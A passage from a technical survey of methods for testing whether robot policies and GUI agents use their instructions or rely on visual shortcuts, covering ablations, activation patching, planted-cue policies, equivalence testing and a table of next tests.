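A further experiment shows that the direct route from the instruction to the action tokens can carry information that affects where the gripper closes. In the orange juice task, the image tokens received the correct instruction while the action tokens received the instruction for another object. The gripper closed at that other object's usual place in 16 of 50 episodes, compared with none when the action tokens received the correct instruction or no instruction.

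### The same failure with different causes

In π0, neither block produced any counted reaches to the moved object. Without the direct route, the gripper still closed at the usual place in 198 of 200 episodes. π0 and π0.5 usually make the same mistake, but only π0.5 shows signs of having located the object. π0 may still have perceived it, since the location could be present in a form that neither the attention measurements nor the blocks reveal.

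The cause can also differ between objects in one policy. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* introduces a correction that strengthens the route through the image and weakens the direct one. At each step in generating a movement, it replaces the policy's prediction v with

v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

where v_g is the part of the prediction that disappears when the image tokens from the main camera can't read the object names, and v_d is the part that disappears without the direct route. With a = 5 and b = 1, π0.5 reached 52.6% of the moved objects on LIBERO-Object instead of 22.0%. Its success in the original scenes fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. For the milk, reaches rose from 0 to 46 of 50. For the barbecue sauce, they stayed at zero, and the words "BBQ sauce" had not drawn attention to the right object in the first place. The correction can strengthen a location signal that the policy already has,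 but it can't supply a missing one.

Fang and colleagues' formula, which amplifies the whole instruction, helped much less here. It raised reaches on LIBERO-Object to 26.6% but reduced those for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 of 50. Most of the gripper's first closes in that task were on the butter, which now stood in the soup's usual place. Amplifying the whole instruction strengthens both of its effects, so it can make an instruction shortcut worse. A policy that doesn't improve under such amplification may therefore still use the instruction.

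The blocking experiments cover only π0.5 and π0, in simulated LIBERO scenes with one type of robot arm. The two routes also don't cleanly separate grounding from memory. In π0.5, the instruction tokens attend to the image before the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens, and information about a remembered place could also pass through the image tokens.

### Exchanging which object and where it is

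Changing an instruction can affect every later stage of a model's processing, so the final movement doesn't show where the instruction's influence ended. Intervening inside the model can help locate that point, because it alters one stage while the input stays fixed. It can also reveal an influence that another cue normally hides, as the direct block did in π0.5.

Chen and colleagues exchanged internal states using a form of activation patching, which copies part of a model's state from one run into another, but their exchange mixed information about the image and the instruction. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) designed pairs of runs that separate the requested object from its location.

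Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. In a second run, the fruits are swapped and the instruction asks for the banana. The arm should reach left in both runs. If a researcher then copies a state from the second run into the first, the arm should go right, where the banana is, if that state represents "banana", but still go left if it represents "left".

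Swann and colleagues applied this test to three policies, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Copying the early state of the object's name redirected the predicted movement to the other object, as expected if that state represents which object to fetch. Copying the information that the action-generating part reads from the vision-language part had almost no effect in such pairs, moving the predicted path by at most 2.2% of the distance between the two reaches. When the two runs had targets in different places, copying this information at three neighbouring layers moved π0.5's path by over 70% of that distance. By this stage, the model has evidently combined the name and the image into a location.

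In π0.5, both image tokens and later instruction tokens can carry this location. The direct route can therefore carry either the object's current location or a remembered one, depending on what the policy has learned, so it is not inherently a shortcut.

The experiments used only the first moment of an episode, 13 pairs of objects and two positions, so they may miss processes that matter later, such as gripping. A test on whole tasks gives the results some support. MolmoBot normally connects its two parts at 36 layers. A version trained with only the three most influential connections succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the full model. In a separate comparison, versions with a single connection averaged 44.5% when it was at an influential layer and 17.8% when it was at an unimportant one.

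### Strong reactions to some words, weak ones to others

Wulff used activation patching on 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations to compare how π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react to different changes in wording. Wulff replaced a word with a synonym or a more general term, reversed a direction such as "left", named an object that appears in no LIBERO scene, or deleted the whole instruction. Wulff then restored the internal state from the original instruction at one layer and measured how the error relative to the demonstrated movement changed.

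Naming an absent object had little effect on either model. For GR00T N1.7, the effect was almost the same as that of using a synonym for an object that was present. This weak reaction could mean that the model doesn't distinguish the nouns well, or that it distinguishes them but gives them little weight because the scene already identifies the task.

The strong reactions to empty instructions and reversed directions also don't show that the models understood the words. As with the false instruction in Agent-ScanKit, the score measures error against the original action, so a model that followed the changed instruction and one that was confused by it would both show a large error. Wulff therefore concludes only that language influences the movement. Testing whether the models use the words correctly would require the demonstrated movement for the new instruction, or a full episode in which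 the arm could go right.

Most of the measurements also estimated the effect of patching from gradients, which takes less compute than copying each state. On the layers where Wulff checked them, the estimates agreed closely with real patching for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). With reversed directions, the estimates for several layers of π0.5 were close to zero where real patching showed a large effect. Conclusions about π0.5 should therefore rest on the real interventions.

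### What attention and decodable information leave open

Attention maps are much easier to produce than any of these interventions, but a large change in behaviour may barely show up in them. When *Seeing Is Not Reaching* blocked π0.5's direct route, reaches to the moved object more than doubled, while attention from the action tokens to that object rose by only about 4% in the typical episode.

Attention is also a poor measure of how much an instruction matters. *Encoded but Not in Control* estimates how much each type of input contributes to π0.5's movements through attention. Instructions account for 26% to 28% on LIBERO but only about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object (from 98.2% to 64.9%) and the standard RoboTwin tasks (from 72.8% to 48.9%).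 One likely reason is that image tokens carry information from the instruction, which the calculation counts as part of the image's contribution.

Generalising from a single example is riskier still. In one case from the same study, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce. Barbecue sauce is also the object whose name failed to direct attention correctly in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. Other names in the same policy, such as "butter", did direct it to the right object, so the example can't represent the policy as a whole.

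Similarly, a linear probe can pick up information that has no effect on a model's movements, because the probe is a separate, simple classifier that the researcher trains. *Encoded but Not in Control* trained such probes to identify the requested object from the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes were almost always right, so the name was still represented inside the models, yet both models usually sent the arm to another object, in simulation and on a real robot.

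These probes also read the states of the instruction tokens, where the name entered the model, so their success there is unsurprising and doesn't show that the model connected the name with an object in the image. A probe that recovered the object's new position from the action tokens would be more informative, though the position might still have no effect on where the arm goes. To test for an effect, a researcher would have to replace the position inside the model and see whether the arm changes course.

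## From a change in score to a claim about the agent

Researchers need a model's weights to intervene inside it, and developers of commercial agents seldom share them. Claims about those agents therefore have to rest on behaviour, often on a change in score. Suppose the photo agent correctly taps "Save" in the editor on 95% of steps, and still does so on 94% after a researcher deletes the instruction. The usual argument from such a result has five premises.

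1. The researcher removed the cue, and the model received the altered input.
2. No other legitimate cue carried the same information.
3. An agent that used the instruction would have behaved differently.
4. The altered input did not itself cause the behaviour.
5. The tested cases represent the agent's ordinary work.

Therefore the agent acts from visual memory.

The argument works by elimination, so if any premise is false, another explanation remains possible. A "legitimate" cue here is anything a careful person could use, such as the remaining text, the action history or an open keyboard.

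### Delivery and redundant cues

A change to the input can fail to reach the model, as happened in LIBERO-PRO's evaluation program. Deletion tests are especially vulnerable because the score stays the same whether the deletion never reached the model or reached it and made no difference. The best control is to log the exact input the model receives and to include a case where the change must affect the result. For a phone agent, this could be a home screen with thirty icons and a request to open one of them. If the agent still opens the right app after the request has supposedly been deleted, the request is still reaching the model.

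When two cues carry the same information, removing one can mislead a researcher even if the removal works perfectly. Zhang and colleagues compared screenshots with page structure. With a blurred target and no structure, two models did little better than guessing. With a correct structure, they were right on 95% and 100% of the blurred targets. Blurring the target therefore has little effect on accuracy when the structure is present, even though the same models can read a clear screenshot without it.

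The remedy is again to remove the cues together as well as separately, and an interaction term summarises the results. Let P₁₁ be the success rate with both cues, P₁₀ and P₀₁ the rates with only one of them, and P₀₀ the rate with neither. The interaction is

I = P₁₁ − P₁₀ − P₀₁ + P₀₀.

In the earlier example of a goal and an atomic instruction, the agent succeeded 95% of the time with either text or both, and 20% of the time with neither, so I is −75 percentage points. A negative value means the cues can replace each other. If the agent instead needed both cues, scoring 95% with both and 20% otherwise, I would be +75 points.

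Removing cues only works for cues the researcher has thought of. Each removal also makes the input stranger, and once the goal, atomic instruction and history are gone, hardly anything resembling a task is left. Replacing the instruction avoids both problems. If the agent taps "Share" when the request changes from saving to sharing, it must have used the request, no matter how many other cues pointed to "Save".

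### What a blank instruction asks for

Anyone who claims that an agent using its instruction would have behaved differently is assuming that a blank instruction has a right response. The agent could ask what the user wants, wait, or do the obvious thing, and the sensible choice depends on the stakes.

Suppose the usual task is the one the user wants with probability p. Completing the right task is worth 1, doing the wrong one costs c, and asking first always leads to the right task but costs q in lost time. Acting without asking has an expected value of p − (1 − p)c, while asking has a value of 1 − q. Acting is therefore better if

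(1 − p)(1 + c) < q.

Let p be 0.95 and q be 0.2. If the penalty for saving a photo by mistake is 1, the left side is 0.1, so the agent should save it. If the penalty for placing an unwanted order is 20, the left side is 1.05, so the agent should ask. An agent that weighs its options well would therefore appear to ignore the missing instruction in the photo app but stop to ask in the shop.

A researcher can remove the ambiguity by adding a rule, such as "If there is no request, do nothing." But the rule is also an instruction and may change the agent's behaviour, as the prompt to check feasibility did in Huang and colleagues' tests. Most robot policies can't ask for clarification. Replacing the request is again the better test because the new request determines the right action.

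An agent may also have a default action that it takes only when the instruction is blank. It would save the photo when told to save it or told nothing, and share it when told to share it. Deleting the instruction to save would not lower its score, even though its actions depend on the instruction whenever there is one.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

If an agent's score falls after an alteration, the unfamiliar input may be the cause. A score that doesn't fall can also be misleading, because the unfamiliar input may trigger a habit that the agent doesn't otherwise follow.

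Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much the alteration itself can lower a model's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new classifiers on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained much useful information that the original classifier couldn't use.

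Hooker and colleagues addressed this by removing the cue from both the training and the test data and retraining. The altered images are then familiar to the model, so a lower score reflects lost information rather than unfamiliar input. However, as with the robot policies trained without instructions, retraining shows what a new model can learn without the cue, not what the existing one uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they end up evaluating a different model. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes the result as an indicator of the key features in the data set, in contrast to tests of a particular model.

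In a toy example from Hooker and colleagues, only four of 16 inputs carried the signal, while a strong disturbance affected all 16. Removing the other 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of the original model but not that of a retrained one. The original model did depend on those 12 inputs, because a least-squares model uses them to cancel the disturbance. Hooker and colleagues treat its drop in accuracy as misleading because the inputs contain no signal, but retraining removed the dependence that a researcher studying the original model would have wanted to find.

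For an existing agent, making the altered input as ordinary as possible is better. Zhang and colleagues compared the false values they had inserted into page structures with 225 disagreements from live websites, using five measures such as edit distance and difference in length. On each measure, at least 93% of the inserted values fell within the middle 90% of the natural range. They also redrew the screen without changing the value on it, and the models answered correctly every time, so redrawing alone did not cause errors. When altering instructions, a researcher can compare the effects of an empty field, a neutral sentence such as "Please continue" and a request about something else. If all three have the same effect, the form of the alteration is unlikely to be the cause of the change in score.

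### Rare requests and ordinary work

A test of ordinary cases will usually miss a shortcut because the shortcut works in those cases. If 98% of requests in the photo editor are to save, an agent that always saves is right 98% of the time. Tests that reveal shortcuts use unusual requests or damaged screens, so critics can object that we learn little from them about normal use.

Cheng and colleagues tested single steps that each agent had already got right. Park and colleagues point out that robustness studies mostly use artificial or temporary changes to the interface, while in real apps the user's own content changes the screens permanently.

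The best reply is to report how the agent handles unusual requests together with how common they are. If 2% of requests are unusual and the agent does the usual thing on 80% of those, the shortcut causes errors on 1.6% of all requests. This figure describes the agent's ordinary work, so estimating it requires usage data that a benchmark can't supply. An agent with this error rate could still use its instructions much of the time. The tested cases don't support the general conclusion that an agent "acts from visual memory".

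### When the score hardly changes

The photo agent's score fell from 95% to 94%, and on a few hundred steps a difference of this size would not be statistically significant. As noted earlier, that alone doesn't make the drop negligible. The two scores count as equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the drop lies entirely between −δ and δ, where δ is a margin that the researcher chose beforehand. (This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a larger drop and one against a larger gain.)

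The margin should depend on how far the score of an agent that relies on its instruction would drop without it. In LIBERO-Goal, such an agent would fall from about 97% to 10%, so a margin of 9 points is about a tenth of that 87-point drop. In LIBERO-Object, the scene already identifies the task, so an agent that normally follows its instructions could score just as well without them. An unchanged score there would not be evidence that an agent ignores its instructions, whatever the margin.

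The number of items needed depends on chance variation between runs. If there is really no difference, the researcher has about a 90% chance of demonstrating equivalence with

n ≈ 10.8 d / δ²

independent items, where d is the share of items whose outcome differs between the two runs. For an agent whose outcomes change on 18% of items by chance alone, a margin of 9 points requires about 240 items, 5 points about 780, and 2 points nearly 4,900. Chance variation is a real concern for screen agents. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, note that an agent can complete a desktop task once and fail when it repeats the same task.

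A cue can still have affected an agent's behaviour even when its success rates with and without the cue are shown to be equivalent. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 169 phone tasks, once with step-by-step instructions and once with only the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 108 tasks in both conditions, but the average share of its actions that strayed from every valid route rose from 12.2% with the detailed steps to 18.6% without them.

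The equal totals don't demonstrate equivalence either. If the outcome changed on 30 of the 169 tasks, 15 in each direction, the 90% interval would extend 5.3 points either way, too wide to establish equivalence within a margin of 5 points. Without the steps, average success across all eleven models was slightly higher, at 35.2% compared with 34.4%, but ten of the eleven strayed more often.

### From a large drop to "it reads its instructions"

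Suppose instead that deleting the instruction lowers the photo agent's success from 95% to 10%. One could argue that the agent must read its instructions, because an agent relying on the screen would have kept its score.

This large drop shows only that the contents of the text field affect behaviour, because three different agents could produce it. The first understands the request and finds the button, so it has to guess when the request is missing. The second uses an instruction shortcut that links words to places on the screen, so without any words it has no learned place to tap. The third does what is usual on the screen whatever the request, but an empty text field is so unfamiliar that it produces unusable output.

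Telling them to share the photo in the editor would distinguish all three, since each would tap a different place.

The robot policy π0 is an example of the second kind. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, it nearly always went to where the requested object used to be. It also lost most of its LIBERO-Object score without an instruction, which on its own might suggest that it reads instructions carefully.

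Unfamiliar input is a bigger problem for the mirrored argument than for the original one. Confusion usually lowers an agent's score, so it can easily produce false evidence that the agent reads its instructions, while it would tend to hide evidence that the agent relies on visual memory.

### Policies with a planted cue

The best way to test whether a probe works is to try it on agents whose shortcuts are already known. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) created such agents in *When Listening Becomes Easier* by planting a visual cue in the training data of robot policies.

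In one experiment, each policy was trained on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each with its own camera angle. The policy was then given the instruction for one task and the camera angle of the other. Each policy ran 40 episodes for each of the four combinations of instruction and camera angle, and the training was repeated three times. An episode counted as following the cue if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

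A second simulated experiment paired a brown background with putting a cube on the left and a white background with putting it on the right. On a real robot, a purple cup went to the left and a green cup to the right, sometimes with a blue towel in the background as an extra cue for the left.

Gerigk and colleagues also tested a training method called task scrubbing. It adds a small network that learns to identify the task from the image alone, while adjusting the policy's visual part to make that harder. This makes the image a less stable source of information about the task and the instruction an easier one to use.

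| Planted cue | Policy | Familiar pairs: success | Crossed pairs: success | Crossed pairs: followed cue | Scrubbed, crossed: success | Scrubbed, crossed: followed cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Camera angle | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| Camera angle | π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| Background | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
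| Background | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| Background | π0.5 | 97% | 0% | 100% | 39% | 39% |
| Cup colour (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour and towel (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older vision-language model. π0.5's results differed between training runs, which the averages don't show. With the camera cue, scrubbing worked in two of three runs, but the policy from the third still followed the cue in about 90% of crossed episodes.

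SmolVLA's results show that a large drop in success does not always mean that an agent is following a shortcut instead of its instruction. With the background cue, its success fell from 98% to 5% on crossed pairs, almost as far as π0's, but it never attempted the task that the background suggested, so the cue had evidently not replaced the instruction. The cue still affected how well SmolVLA carried out the task, since scrubbing raised success on crossed pairs to 86%.

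Planting a cue therefore guarantees only that the cue predicts the task in the training data. The crossed test is needed to show which policies follow the cue. Those policies can then serve as known positives for another probe, with SmolVLA and most of the scrubbed policies as known negatives.

Gerigk and colleagues did this for a measure of their own, the action margin. Let h be the policy's internal state on a crossed pair, c_task its average state on the familiar pair with the same instruction, and c_cue its average state on the familiar pair with the same visual cue. Then

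m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

A positive m means the internal state is closer to the state for the cue's task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, ranking the policies by m gave much the same order as ranking them by behaviour (Kendall's rank correlation τ = 0.83).

The known cases also revealed a weakness in language share, which estimates how much the instruction shifts the internal state compared with the cue. When Gerigk and colleagues trained policies to pay less attention to the image, language share rose above 90% in all of them, yet π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of crossed episodes.

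They did not try blank instructions or hidden targets on these policies, so the error rates of those probes remain unknown. Measuring them would take fairly little work, because the policies and the crossed results already exist.

### From planted to natural shortcuts

A probe that misses a planted shortcut shouldn't be trusted to find natural ones, which are usually harder to detect. Even a probe that finds the planted shortcut may miss natural ones. The planted cues agreed with the task in every demonstration, there were only two tasks, and the researchers knew which cues to cross. A natural cue may agree with the task only most of the time, overlap with several others, and be one that nobody has thought of.

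Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this last problem by testing methods that explain a model's decisions. They built models that verifiably relied on planted signals. The explanations were ineffective when their user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if it was inconspicuous, like a blurred background. Some methods also indicated that a model relied on a signal when it didn't. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reported that explanations do contain a significant amount of information about unknown signals. Both findings can be right, since explanations may contain information that a person can't spot.

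This problem affects some cue-removal probes more than others. To think of crossing backgrounds with tasks, a researcher must already suspect that the agent relies on the background. Replacing the instruction only requires another feasible request, and the agent's failure to follow it will show up whatever visual cue is responsible. Replacement should therefore carry over better to natural shortcuts, though it won't identify the cue.

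The strength of a positive result also depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose a probe flags 90% of the agents that use a shortcut and 20% of those that don't. If half of all agents use one, 82% of the flagged agents do. If only one in ten uses one, the figure is 33%. For natural shortcuts, neither the error rates nor the frequency is known, so a positive result could be strong or weak evidence.

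Retraining offers a partial check, in more natural conditions, on whether the probes measure what they are meant to. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on scenes where familiar instructions required new movements, then repeated their 381 changed-instruction and changed-scene probes. Correct or nearly correct behaviour rose from 27% to 48%, and familiar but usually wrong behaviour fell from 69% to 47%, as expected if the probes are valid. However, the retrained policy also differed in which parts of the model had been trained, so the new data may not account for the whole change.

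### Frontier agents and whole tasks

Most of the direct evidence about memory in screen agents comes from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters working on single steps. Researchers have run related single-step tests on some proprietary models, for example by giving gpt-5.4 false page structures and GPT-5 impossible requests. No published study appears to have deleted or replaced the user's goal for a frontier computer-use agent and then followed the agent through whole tasks.

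The comparison by Zhang, Liang and colleagues comes closest. It covers whole tasks and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. But it withholds only the detailed steps, which an agent can work out from the goal it is still given. So the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol's success did not change is not evidence that it ignores text.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, kept the instruction and disturbed the interface with, for example, pop-ups, delays or misleading labels. They ran seven agent programs, six with GPT-5.5 and one with Claude Opus 4.8, on 207 tasks. The share of tasks a program completed at least once in three attempts fell by 14% to 79% relative to its undisturbed runs. These are nuisance changes, so the failures may come from poor recovery from interruptions or the ten-step limit. Even when an agent succeeded both with and without a disturbance, its two paths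 differed considerably. Comparing pairs of undisturbed runs would show how much of this difference is due to chance.

Ordinary benchmarks now use much longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others on tasks of up to 500 steps, with screenshots as input. Tasks this long would suit replacement tests, since an agent could follow a changed request at first and later drift back to the usual task.

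Single-step results can overstate or understate how much a mistake affects the whole task. An agent may correct the mistake on a later screen, or the mistake may take it somewhere it can't get back from. Zhang and colleagues gave three open models a false page structure at the first step of short web tasks and correct information afterwards. On tasks that normally take one click, the models noticed the problem and recovered in 41% to 63% of cases. On longer tasks, they recovered in at most 3% of cases after following the false structure at the first step.

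The findings on small open models show that current training methods can produce shortcuts and that an agent can score highly while relying on them. The rates measured in these models don't apply to frontier agents. Even models of the same size lost anywhere from 6.6 to 97.7 points under the same false instruction in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. Larger models don't reliably do better either, as the mixed results of Qwen3-VL-30B with false page structures showed. Frontier agents may well depend less on shortcuts because they were trained on more varied tasks, but nobody has shown this with a suitable test.

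### Result patterns and the next test

| Result | Explanations still possible | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The score holds without the instruction | Scene shortcut; sound inference; other text that names the task; a default for blank requests | Ask for something else that is possible on the same screen |
| The score holds without either of two cues but falls without both | The cues can replace each other | Make the two cues disagree and see which one the agent follows |
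| The score falls without the instruction | Grounded use; instruction shortcut; confusion caused by the blank | Replace the instruction and move the target |
| The agent does the usual task after a new request | Scene shortcut; an instruction shortcut that leads to the same place; inability to do the new task | Use a scene where the usual places differ, and check that the agent can do the new task elsewhere |
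| The agent goes to the named object's old place | Scene shortcut; instruction shortcut | Request the object in a scene that usually goes with another task |
| The agent fails on a new combination and follows neither shortcut | Missing skill; unfamiliar image; conflicting cues that stop the action | Test the same movement and the same image separately |
| The agent repeats its click on a hidden button | Remembered position; inference from neighbouring elements; a button that is still partly visible | Move the button and its neighbours together |
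| The difference in score is not significant | No effect; an effect too small for the sample; gains and losses that cancel out; a different route to the same result | Set an equivalence margin, add items, and compare individual pairs and paths |
| The agent follows new requests in new combinations | Grounded use; combinations that were in the training data after all | Check the training data, then try new objects and whole tasks |
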